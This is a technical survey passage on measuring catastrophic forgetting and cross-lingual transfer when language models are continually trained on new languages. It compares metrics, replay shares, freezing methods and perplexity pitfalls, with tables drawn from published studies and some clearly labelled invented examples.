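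Their method chooses which weights to protect before training on the new language. It runs 500 samples of the model's original instruction data through the network and scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it. It then adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, freezes the top-scoring half of the columns, and trains the rest. The table gives averages over the five adapted 7-billion-parameter models. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

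| Test | Starting model | Full training | AdaLoRA | Shielded updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 61.8 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 60.6 |
| Belebele, English | 88.0 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Global-MMLU, added languages | 30.4 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 33.3 |
| Belebele, added languages | 33.4 | 39.3 | 31.8 | 40.3 |

Full training kept about 90% of the model's above-chance score on English MMLU, and the shielded method kept about 97%. The shielded models also learned slightly more of the new languages than the fully trained ones, so protecting English did not measurably reduce learning at this setting. AdaLoRA kept English nearly as well but showed no detectable gains in the new languages on these tests. The gains are small in absolute terms. The adapted models score 33.3% on Global-MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%.

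Yamaguchi and colleagues' headline figures look more dramatic, with an average English loss of 20.3% for full training and 3.4% for their method. Those averages include chat and instruction-following tests, where scores fell far more than on the exam-style tests. They rightly exclude translation into English, although the results list it among the English tests. Its score rose by about half because translating from Igbo requires knowing Igbo, so including it would have hidden much of the English loss.

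After ordinary training of all the weights, Qwen 1.8B kept 38% of its margin above chance on English MMLU, Qwen 7B kept 80%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 90%. Llama 3 8B, whose training data included a lot of English, kept 97%. The Qwen pair supports the idea that larger models forget less, since only the size differed. Whether newer models also forget less is unclear, because the OLMo runs used less than a hundredth as much new text as the Qwen runs, and shorter training gives less opportunity for forgetting. None of these published comparisons holds the amount of text fixed while changing the generation of the model.

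Using Igbo and the 7-billion-parameter model, Yamaguchi and colleagues varied only the share of weights they froze, from none to 87.5% in steps of 12.5 points. As they froze more, English scores generally rose and Igbo scores tended to fall, with a sharp drop on the Igbo MMLU above 37.5%. They advise freezing at least 60% of the weights if English matters most and less than 40% if the new language does.

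## Experiments that train on one language after another

Developers often add languages in several rounds, as text becomes available. Comparing the model's scores before the first round and after the last doesn't show which round caused a loss or whether a later round undid it. To find out, researchers train a model on several languages in a fixed order and test it on all of them after each round.

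### The score matrix

The usual way to record results comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in a row. It uses a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. When the tasks are languages, each row is a stage of training and each column is a language.

The scores below are invented. A model learns Greek, then Turkish, then Hindi, and takes a four-option test in each language after every stage.

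| Invented scores, % correct | Greek | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| After Greek | 60 | 35 | 30 |
| After Greek and Turkish | 64 | 58 | 33 |
| After Greek, Turkish and Hindi | 52 | 53 | 55 |

The average final score is the mean of the bottom row, with $T$ standing for the number of languages:

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}=\frac{52+53+55}{3}=53.3$$

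Backward transfer is the effect of later training on a language learned earlier. It compares the final score in each language with the score just after the model trained on it, and leaves out the last language, since no training follows it:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)=\frac{(52-60)+(53-58)}{2}=-6.5$$

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a language learned later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took the score in each language just before the model trained on it and subtracted $b_j$, the score of a network with random weights:

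$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\right)=\frac{(35-25)+(33-25)}{2}=9$$

Backward transfer misses part of what happened to Greek, which rose to 64 during the Turkish stage before it fell to 52. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measured forgetting from the best earlier score:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right)=\frac{(64-52)+(58-53)}{2}=8.5$$

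In their example, accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. The loss is 0.2 by backward transfer and 0.3 by the peak-based measure. The peak-based figure can never be the smaller of the two, because the scores it takes the maximum of include the one just after training. It is also biased upward, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy, and testing more often increases the measured forgetting.

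Later papers kept the name "forward transfer" but changed the calculation. *Cross-lingual Continual Learning* (M'hamdi, Ren and May, 2022) compares the score just after training on a language with that of a model trained on that language alone. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning* (Winata, Xie and colleagues, 2023) averages the scores on languages the model has not yet been trained on, without subtracting a baseline. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score just before training on a task from the score just after. If models trained on Turkish alone and Hindi alone would score 54 and 56, the four versions give very different numbers on the invented matrix.

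| Version of forward transfer | Result on the invented matrix |
|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 9.0 |
| M'hamdi and colleagues | 1.5 |
| Winata and colleagues | 32.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 22.5 |

Definitions of forgetting vary too. M'hamdi and colleagues average the peak-based measure over every stage after the first, so the rise in the Greek score during the Turkish stage counts as forgetting of −4 and lowers the result from 8.5 to 2.25.

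### A model cannot forget what it never learned

Suppose the model had learned no Turkish, and scored 25% both after the Turkish stage and at the end. Its backward transfer in Turkish would be zero, better than the −5 of the model that did learn some. One of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's baselines gave each task its own small network, which later tasks could not change. On rotated handwritten digits, its backward transfer was 0.00, but its average accuracy was only 56%, compared with 83% for a single network trained on the same data in shuffled order. The same thing happens in robotics, where *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) traces some low forgetting scores to models that had failed to learn the new tasks.

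Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a companion measure, intransigence, for this reason. It is a reference model's score on the newest task minus the sequential model's score on that task, where the reference model is trained on all the data so far at once. *NIRANTAR* (2025), which adds languages and subject areas to speech recognisers in sequence, reports intransigence alongside both kinds of transfer. The reference model is not trained in stages, so its forgetting is always zero. It can therefore be a baseline for final scores but not for forgetting.

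### Six languages, then fifty-one

The first of the language studies, by M'hamdi and colleagues in 2022, used labelled examples rather than raw text. They trained multilingual BERT, an older model that processes text but does not generate it, to recognise what a user wants from a digital assistant. They trained it on commands in English, German, French, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, one language at a time, and repeated the training in six orders chosen so that each language appeared once in each position.

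Averaged over the language orders, plain sequential training ended at 91.06% accuracy, with 2.93 points of forgetting. A model trained on all six languages together reached 94.25%. Retraining at each stage on all the data collected so far reduced forgetting to 0.11 points.

Forgetting depended heavily on the order of the languages. It was 1.52 points when training went from the language with the most training sentences (English) to the one with the fewest (Thai), and 5.52 points in the reverse order. M'hamdi and colleagues suspected that the unequal amounts of data caused the gap, so they cut every language to 9,219 training sentences and ran both orders again. Forgetting was still 1.25 points in the first order and 5.81 in the reverse. They did not determine the cause, but suggested biases from the original pretraining or properties of the languages themselves.

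They also measured forgetting after a single step from one language to another. Under plain sequential training, it ranged from about 0.5 to 2.0 points depending on the languages, so an evaluator who tested only a pair near the low end could have concluded that forgetting was a minor problem.

Winata and colleagues scaled up this design in 2023. They trained XLM-R, another multilingual model that processes text but does not generate it, on two tasks in 51 languages and on a third, WikiAnn, in 40. WikiAnn tests how well a model finds the names of people, places and organisations. They ran each method five times with the languages in random order. Scores are F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 100.

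On WikiAnn, plain sequential training had a backward transfer of −16.90. Replay improved this to −10.75, and A-GEM, which uses stored examples to block weight changes that would raise the loss on them, improved it to −11.87. The paper's own method, LR ADJUST, multiplies the learning rate by a constant below one whenever a new language arrives, down to a set minimum. Adding LR ADJUST improved backward transfer to −3.79 for replay and −3.59 for A-GEM.

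Most of that improvement came from adjusting the learning rate, which cut the loss from 16.90 to 4.19 without replay or A-GEM. A lower learning rate could do this simply by teaching the model less, and backward transfer would not show that. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since average scores over the languages seen so far also moved closer to those of the jointly trained model.

How much the model forgot depended heavily on the task. When the task was recognising the user's intent, plain sequential training lost only 3.15 points. Winata and colleagues also tried training on languages from the same family one after another, but this did no better than a random order.

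Their printed formula for backward transfer takes the final scores from row $T-1$, the second-to-last stage. Applied as written, it gives +2 for the invented matrix instead of −6.5. This is probably an indexing error, and the difference would be small with 40 languages, but later work repeats the formula.

### English followed by three Nordic languages

The experiments in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues, 2023) are closer to the continual pretraining that developers do. The researchers trained text-generating models on raw text, first in English and then in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, in every possible order. They used the same amount of text per language and three model sizes (126 million, 356 million and 1.3 billion parameters). They scored each model by its loss on held-out text, where lower is better. One sequence at the smallest size went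 as follows.

| Languages so far | English loss | Danish loss | Icelandic loss | Norwegian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.45 | 4.85 | 6.38 | 5.44 |
| + Icelandic | 4.43 | – | 2.58 | – |
| + Danish | 3.20 | 2.52 | 5.33 | – |
| + Norwegian | 3.35 | 3.33 | 5.12 | 3.02 |

Training on Icelandic made the model much worse at English, but training on Danish then more than reversed the damage. By the end, the model predicted English slightly better than it had after training on English alone, so backward transfer for English is positive. The peak-based measure still shows a little forgetting, because the final English loss is slightly above the best earlier loss of 3.20. The model forgot much more Icelandic, as training on Danish erased more than 70% of the improvement from the Icelandic stage.

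Forward transfer was almost always positive. A language usually reached a lower loss when the model had already trained on other languages, whichever they were, than when it started from random weights. The clearest exception was Icelandic directly after English in the smallest model, where the loss was 2.58, compared with 2.55 from scratch. Backward transfer was positive in some cases and negative in others. Training on Icelandic worsened performance on every earlier language, while training on Danish always improved performance on English, and training on Norwegian usually did.

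Some of that help may be accidental replay, from English text mixed into the new languages' training data. An automatic language detector classed 1.32% of the Danish examples, 3.16% of the Norwegian and 0.48% of the Icelandic as English. At the smallest size, a model trained only on the Danish text reached an English loss of 3.34, lower than the English-only model's 3.45. But the amount of stray English can't fully explain the help, because the Danish text contained less than half as much as the Norwegian and helped more. Gogoulou and colleagues think similarity in syntax also plays a part.

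Gogoulou's larger models had lower losses in every language but forgot roughly as much as the smaller ones. Li and colleagues found instead that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot far less than the 1.8-billion one. Both results may be right, because Gogoulou's largest model is smaller than either Qwen model, and forgetting measured in loss need not match forgetting measured in exam scores.

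### Fifty-two languages and effects over several steps

In *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) investigated which languages cause the loss. They trained XLM-R to label details such as times and places in users' commands, using 52 languages one after another in five different orders. Full training ended with an average F1 of 66.2, compared with 75.0 for joint training.

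LoRA did worse when all the languages shared one module, with an average F1 of about 60 to 61 and a backward transfer of −0.12 to −0.14 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with −0.08 for full training. This is contrary to LoRA's reputation for forgetting less. Giving each language its own module avoided the problem and produced an average F1 of 72 to 73, but required storing 52 modules.

To trace effects over several stages, Khelli and colleagues introduced two multi-hop measures. Let $P_i$ be the average score over all the languages trained so far, after stage $i$. For a language trained at stage $i$ and a distance of $h$ further stages,

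$$\text{MFT}_h=P_{i+h}-P_{i-1},\qquad \text{MBT}_h=P_i-P_{i-h-1}$$

They interpret the forward measure (MFT) as a language's ability to pass on knowledge to later languages, and the backward measure (MBT) as its ability to keep the knowledge it has received. The formulas don't support the second reading well, because MBT uses no score from after the language's own training stage and so can't show whether later training erased that language.

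The two measures are also the same quantity, assigned to different languages. In the invented matrix, $P$ is 60, 61 and 53.3 at the three stages. The drop of 6.7 from the first stage to the third is both the one-step MFT of Turkish and the one-step MBT of Hindi.

Averaging over a growing set of languages causes another problem. In the invented matrix, Greek rose by four points at the Turkish stage, but $P$ rose by only one because Turkish joined the average at 58. If Turkish had joined at 50, $P$ would have fallen by three points even without any forgetting.

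Even so, some of the findings look sound. Chinese and Japanese brought the largest falls in the average. In the detailed scores from one order, training on Chinese lowered results in many other languages but raised them in Japanese, which shares characters with Chinese. The finding about German is less secure. German brought the largest rise but ranked much lower on MBT, and Khelli and colleagues think its position in the sequence may be the reason. They tested only five orders of the 52 languages, so each language appeared in only a few positions, and in one order they deliberately put the most damaging languages near the end.

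### When replay removes the effect of order

The largest order effect in recent work involves only three languages. In *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models*, K, Somani and colleagues (2026) trained small adapter modules in XLM-R to recognise users' intent, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Without replay, average accuracy was 84.57% after training on English, then French, then Spanish, but 75.33% after English, then Spanish, then French. Joint training reached 92.38%.

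Replaying English sentences with half the words swapped for words from the other languages brought the two orders to 89.55% and 89.87%. A sequence that went from English to Hindi to Bengali had lost little even without replay (91.67%, against 92.18% for joint training), and replay did not improve it. Results from a single order therefore can't show how much a model forgets under a given method, or how much replay would help.

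### Adding the starting model to the matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formulas assume that the network starts with no skill. *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning* (2021) includes a row for scores before training, but fills it with those of a randomly initialised network. That row means little for a starting model that already reads English well and other languages to some extent. Owodunni and Kumar's *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) reports enough scores to show what changes when the row holds the starting model's scores instead.

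The LayRA study added Galician and Swahili to Llama 3.1 8B, in both orders, with about 1.2 billion tokens of each and no replay. LayRA applies LoRA only to the first ten and last two layers, on the theory that the middle layers of such models work mostly in English. The second stage adds only half of the new weight change. The table shows results on PAWS-X, the paraphrase test, where chance is 50%.

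| PAWS-X, % correct | English | Galician | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.45 | 63.55 | 61.00 |
| After Galician | 67.15 | 65.25 | 50.35 |
| After Galician, then Swahili | 66.80 | 55.65 | 53.75 |

Training on Galician removed nearly all of the model's skill at this test in Swahili. Forward transfer to Swahili is therefore −10.65 when measured from the starting model. This loss doesn't show when chance is the baseline, which gives +0.35. Training on Swahili afterwards recovered only 3.4 points.

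The standard measures of forgetting exclude the last language. *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022), a survey, does so on the grounds that the last task has no forgetting. But Swahili, the last language here, ended 7.25 points below the starting model. If the maximum in the forgetting formula includes stage 0 and the formula is applied to every column, including English, the losses are 0.65 points for English, 9.60 for Galician and 7.25 for Swahili.

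Results on other tests were better. On the inference test XNLI, both added languages ended more than four points above the starting model. The sign of forward transfer still depends on the baseline, though. Swahili scored 34.66% after the Galician stage, which is 1.3 points above chance but 4.6 below the starting model.

Recent work outside language adaptation makes similar additions. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) computes forward transfer from scores taken before the first training stage. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (2026) tests on general-purpose benchmarks in addition to the matrix, and those benchmark scores would correspond to the English column here.

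### Equal averages and a real trade-off

Owodunni and Kumar's two training orders both averaged 66.37% on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, but their scores differed in every language.

| XCOPA, % correct | English | Spanish | Italian | Thai | Swahili | Galician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0 | 81.4 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 57.6 | 68.53 |
| Galician, then Swahili | 81.0 | 74.4 | 64.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 66.37 |
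| Swahili, then Galician | 83.0 | 76.4 | 62.0 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 66.37 |

Most of these differences are a couple of points or less and could be noise. The English scores are all whole numbers, so the test probably had about 100 questions, and two points would be two questions. In both orders, the shared average combines larger changes, with gains of 1.6 to 5.0 points in the added languages and losses of 5.0 to 10.6 points in Spanish and Italian.

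Owodunni and Kumar say that training on the related language second, Galician after Swahili, improves retention. Their averages for this order are better on XNLI and PAWS-X, tied on XCOPA and slightly worse on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story. Averaging the weights of two separately adapted models avoids having to choose an order. It did better than either sequence on PAWS-X and XCOPA, and about as well on the other two tests.

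After the Galician stage, they trained on Swahili and then added different fractions of the resulting weight change to the model. Varying the fraction makes it possible to look for a trade-off.

| Fraction of the Swahili change added | English XNLI, % | Galician XNLI, % | Swahili XNLI, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.81 | 54.02 | 34.66 |
| 0.3 | 54.58 | 54.32 | 40.92 |
| 0.5 | 54.74 | 52.01 | 43.86 |
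| 0.8 | 53.09 | 44.66 | 46.71 |
| 1.0 | 48.15 | 37.23 | 45.30 |

Applying up to 0.3 of the update improved Swahili by six points without lowering Galician. Between 0.3 and 0.8, Galician lost about 1.7 points for each point Swahili gained. Beyond 0.8, all three languages got worse. A study that compared only no update with the full update would have found a gain of 10.6 points in Swahili and a loss of 16.8 in Galician, and missed the much better settings in between.

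### Where in the model the score comes from

All these matrices depend on the model's final answers, which can be wrong because the model has lost knowledge or because its output layer no longer uses that knowledge correctly. Kim and colleagues separated these two causes in experiments on sequences of text-classification tasks, not languages. They computed backward transfer from the model's ordinary output, from a new classifier trained on its frozen internal representations, and from how well those representations separate the classes without a trained classifier.

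The ordinary output often showed severe forgetting, the new classifier almost none, and the third measure something in between. The measure also affected whether models that forgot less learned less. With the ordinary output, the correlation between backward transfer and the paper's version of forward transfer averaged only −0.13 and changed sign from model to model. With the third measure, it averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and metric.

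## Loss on held-out text

The tests in the previous sections need questions, answer keys and a scoring method, and few languages have good ones. Loss needs only text. Gogoulou and colleagues scored their Nordic models this way, and many developers do the same throughout a training run. Before training starts, they set aside some text in each language, and at regular intervals they compute the model's loss on it. Forgetting and gain are then two differences:

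$$F = L^{\text{original}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{original}}_{\text{before}}, \qquad G = L^{\text{added}}_{\text{before}} - L^{\text{added}}_{\text{after}}$$

Because perplexity is $e^L$, forgetting of $F$ multiplies the model's perplexity on the old text by $e^F$. A rise of 0.1 in the loss makes perplexity about 10% higher, and a rise of 0.69 doubles it.

The measure takes only one pass over the text and needs no prompts. It also detects small changes. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when the model gets half of them right, so a one-point fall could easily be noise. A held-out set of a million tokens gives a million probabilities, each of which changes slightly when the weights change. The measure also has no chance level to correct for.

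Developers usually plot held-out loss on the original language and on the added language against the number of training steps or tokens. A horizontal line often marks the target, which is the loss of a model trained on all the text together. Loss on the original language typically jumps early in training and then levels off or declines, while loss on the added language falls steeply and then flattens.

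### An English model trained on German

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues ran an early large experiment of this kind. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection, and then trained it on 200 billion tokens of German web text. To test a milder change, they separately trained the Pile-pretrained model on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection.

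Loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 after training on the newer English text and by 1.39 after training on the German text. The German training raised perplexity on the Pile from about 9 to 35. Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the German run with different shares of replay, keeping the total number of tokens fixed.

| Replay share | Loss on original English text | Loss on German text |
|---|---|---|
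| Starting model | 2.17 | – |
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained on both from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 |

With 25% replay, the English loss ended 1.23 lower than without replay, which removed 88% of the forgetting. Since only the replay share varies, the table also shows that more replay lowers the English loss but raises the German loss, and that this trade-off becomes less favorable at higher shares. The first 1% of replay lowered the English loss by 0.73 and raised the German loss by 0.01. Going from 25% to 50% lowered the English loss by only 0.09 and raised the German loss by 0.06.

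The table omits the starting model's loss on German because the published figure is doubtful. The paper lists 2.70 for both German and SlimPajama, which looks like a copying error. The gain in German is therefore unknown, but the final losses can still be compared.

At this size, the models scored close to chance on all the German tests except HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 31.2%. Ibrahim and colleagues saw improvement when they read samples of the models' German output, so the loss reflected learning that the tests were too hard to detect. The average English test score fell from 33.95% to 29.20% without replay and to 32.48% with 25% replay. Replay therefore prevented 69% of the fall in test scores, compared with 88% of the rise in loss.

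The loss curves during training showed that restarting at a high learning rate caused a brief spike in loss on both old and new text. Raising the rate gradually prevented the spike, but after 50 billion tokens the choice made no difference. Differences between replay shares also appeared very early, so a developer can compare several shares in short trial runs. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a model of about 10 billion parameters only on the milder change. It forgot 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the small model. This result is little evidence of how a large model would handle a new language.

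### French, German and Chinese at several model sizes

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. Here they added replayed text on top of the new text, so a 50% replay share doubled the computation. They also tried Reptile, a method that undoes nine tenths of the change in the weights after every 500 batches.

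They report two averages over the three languages. Learned loss is the loss in each language just after the model trained on it, and retained loss is the loss at the end of the whole sequence. Forgetting is retained loss minus learned loss. Their printed formula for a separate forgetting score has its sign reversed, so a model that forgets would get a negative score. The table gives the English figures.

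| Model size and replay share | English loss after the English stage | English loss at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million, 0% | 3.60 | 4.70 | 1.10 |
| 99 million, 50% | 3.00 | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 560 million, 0% | 3.30 | 4.20 | 0.90 |
| 560 million, 50% | 2.55 | 3.12 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion, 0% | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion, 50% | 2.30 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 6 billion, 0% | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
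| 6 billion, 50% | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.07 |

Larger models forgot steadily less, and replay reduced forgetting at every size. For the largest model, however, the losses at the end of the sequence alone greatly exaggerate how much replay protected it. The 6-billion-parameter model finished with an English loss of 2.00 without replay and 1.17 with it, but 0.80 of that 0.83 gap already existed before the model had seen any French. The published algorithm replays stored text from the first step, so it repeats English during the English stage. This is extra training rather than protection against forgetting. Its effect is surprisingly large for repeated text, and the paper doesn't explain it.

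Adding Reptile to replay lowered the average final loss further at all four sizes, with almost no extra computation. Abbes and colleagues also asked whether a developer with more computing power should use it for replay or for a larger model. They concluded that 25% replay was a better use than a larger model, but 50% replay was not. Lower loss did not always come with higher test scores. The largest model had a lower loss in all three languages with 50% replay than with 25%, but its score on a test of biomedical research questions was 64.9% with 50% replay and 73.2% with 25%.

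Another group studied how the size of an English model affects its later training on Chinese, using 40 sizes from about 50 million to 5.5 billion parameters. Such scaling studies fit a formula to the loss of many models and use it to predict the loss at other sizes. For a model of $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens of Chinese, the group used

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}N^{\gamma}}$$

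$E$ is the loss that no model could avoid, the second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. For models trained on Chinese from scratch, $\gamma$ was close to zero. For models that started from English it was 0.08, so larger models learned more from each Chinese token. But the larger English models had also been trained on more English text, so the fit can't separate the benefit of size from the benefit of better English pretraining. The models that started from English needed 25% to 50% fewer tokens than those trained from scratch to reach the same Chinese loss.

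In the same experiments, the English loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 2.40 to 3.68 when it trained on Chinese alone. With replay, the English loss rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Replay shares from 1% to 80% all gave about the same Chinese loss when the group plotted it against the computation used for Chinese only. This doesn't contradict the slightly worse German results that Ibrahim and colleagues found with replay, because the horizontal axes differ. Replay leaves fewer Chinese tokens in a fixed budget, but it did not make each one less useful.

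*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) has since extended scaling studies to 774 training runs and over 400 languages. It measured how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others, and derived a rule for how much model size and data must grow to add languages without losing performance.

### When loss recovers and test scores do not

The most recent replay experiments, by Thede and colleagues, measured forgetting both as the rise in loss on held-out general text and as the fall in scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. The table shows their German runs. "Selected replay" is their method, which picks documents by how much the model has forgotten them. For the two larger models, a smaller model picked the documents.

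| Starting model | Replay | Rise in general loss | Fall in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 0.419 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fixed 32% | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Selected | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| Nemotron-30B | None | 0.437 | 0.050 |
| Nemotron-30B | Fixed 32% | 0.130 | 0.023 |
| Nemotron-30B | Selected | 0.076 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | None | 0.483 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Fixed 32% | 0.027 | 0.044 |
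| Qwen3.5-35B | Selected | 0.024 | 0.050 |

For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fixed 32% share removed 95% of the rise in loss but only 64% of the fall in test scores. A developer who looked only at the loss would think forgetting had almost disappeared. For the two larger models, which method is better also depends on whether the methods are judged by loss or by test scores, though the differences in test scores are small enough to be noise.

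Thede and colleagues suspect that their choice of text affected the results. Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining data, so they used data from NVIDIA's Nemotron models instead, for replay and for measuring the loss. A model can recover its loss on this substitute text without recovering everything it learned from its own pretraining data. The average loss also hides differences between kinds of text. In the run on a smaller Nemotron model, German training raised the loss most on categories of general web text and much less on mathematics textbooks. Developers can make the measure more informative with little extra work by computing the loss separately for each category.

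When the old training data is missing, the model can generate the replay text itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tests this with a tiny model that learns addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed each earlier skill. Adding examples of the old tasks that the model had generated eliminated the forgetting. These tasks are simple enough for the model to reproduce exactly, which is not true of English as a whole.

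### Why perplexity needs a fixed vocabulary

Loss and perplexity are computed per token, so they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 50. The second model's loss per token is twice as high, although it predicts the passage equally well. This matters whenever developers expand the vocabulary before training on a new language.

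Mundra and colleagues report that expanding Llama 2's vocabulary reduced the average number of tokens per word from 7.47 to 2.83 in Hindi and from 12.66 to 2.83 in Tamil. The English average barely changed, from 2.89 to 2.87, so a per-token measure remains usable for English retention after such an expansion, but not for the gain in Hindi.

The repair is to divide the total loss by something that the vocabulary can't change, such as the number of characters $C$. If the text has $T$ tokens and a loss per token of $L$, then

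$$L_{\text{char}} = \frac{T}{C}\,L$$

This example uses a Hindi passage of 1,000 words and 5,000 characters, including 1,000 spaces. The token counts below follow from the figures of Mundra and colleagues, but the losses per token are invented.

| | Before, with the old vocabulary | After, with the expanded vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7,470 | 2,830 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Perplexity | 2.7 | 7.4 |
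| Total loss | 7,470 | 5,660 |
| Loss per character | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Bits per byte | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The model's total loss on the Hindi passage fell by 24%, and its loss per character fell by the same proportion. Its perplexity rose sharply, which wrongly suggests that it became much worse at Hindi. Many evaluators divide the loss by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than characters, and then divide by $\ln 2$ to convert the result to bits. A Hindi character normally takes three bytes and a space takes one, so the passage has 13,000 bytes.

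Neither version can be compared across languages, because a character carries more information in some scripts than in others. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 23.64 in Basque and 4.36 in Arabic, though its training text contained almost nothing in either language. The lower figure probably doesn't mean the model was better at Arabic. Its vocabulary likely breaks Arabic words into very small pieces, and after the first piece the next ones are easy to guess.

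The same problem affects averages over languages. Ibrahim and colleagues ranked replay shares by the average of the English and German losses, and 50% came first. Their vocabulary came only from the English Pile, and the German losses were about half the size of the English ones. The average of the two has no clear meaning, although each language's losses are sound on their own.

### Similar perplexity, different abilities

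Even with a fixed vocabulary, a model's perplexity on new text can be a poor guide to what it can do. The clearest evidence comes from Elhady and colleagues' study of Basque, Arabic and Indonesian, the worked example in the first section. They trained each starting model on the new language twice, once with English as 20% of the tokens and once with no English. They then measured perplexity on held-out text in the new language, and accuracy on Copain and on exams written in that language.

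| Starting model and added language | Perplexity: with English / without | Exam, %: before / with / without | Copain, %: before / with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.43 / 34.14 / 28.89 | 44.67 / 43.43 / 20.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.52 / 42.52 / 35.20 | 49.23 / 47.80 / 29.43 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.45 / 34.34 / 32.67 | 44.67 / 32.60 / 23.80 |
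| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.65 / 30.79 / 26.92 | 44.67 / 30.79 / 27.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.31 / 55.75 / 54.84 | 41.32 / 42.04 / 41.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.22 / 49.39 / 45.95 | 51.90 / 50.23 / 43.59 |

Perplexity was almost the same whether a model was trained with or without English, and in three of the six pairs it was slightly lower without English. But the version trained with English scored higher on the exams in all six pairs. The same was true on a set of Basque school maths problems where the model writes out its answer. Llama 2 7B solved 2.4% of these problems before training, 9.6% after training with English and 1.9% after training without it.

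Copain is meant to explain the gap. It tests in-context learning, the ability to infer from examples in a prompt what kind of answer to give, separately from knowledge of the new language. It has seven tasks of 150 items each. Five use lists of three items, from which the model must pick the largest, smallest or middle number, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. The other two use lists of four numbers, from which it must pick the only even or only odd one. A prompt might contain "12, 47, 30: 47" and "88, 5, 61: 88" and end with "19, 26, 73:". An answer counts only if it matches exactly. Two of the tasks use Latin letters, so the test is not quite neutral for a model that has just been trained on billions of tokens of Arabic.

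### The early collapse and the partial recovery

Elhady and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B repeatedly while training it on Basque. When the training data included no English, the model's Copain score fell nearly to zero in the first few steps, then climbed slowly to 20% by step 10,000, less than half of the starting score. When the data included English, the score declined mildly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed level. The perplexity curves of the two runs looked alike throughout.

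The exam scores diverged later. When the training data included English, accuracy on the Basque exams rose by about 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, but without English it never rose as sharply. An evaluator who watched only exam accuracy would have noticed a problem around step 3,000, long after it began.

To look for earlier signs, Elhady and colleagues computed perplexity on the exam answers instead of on ordinary Basque text. For $N$ questions $q_i$ with solved examples $c_i$ and answer labels $a_i$, the measure is

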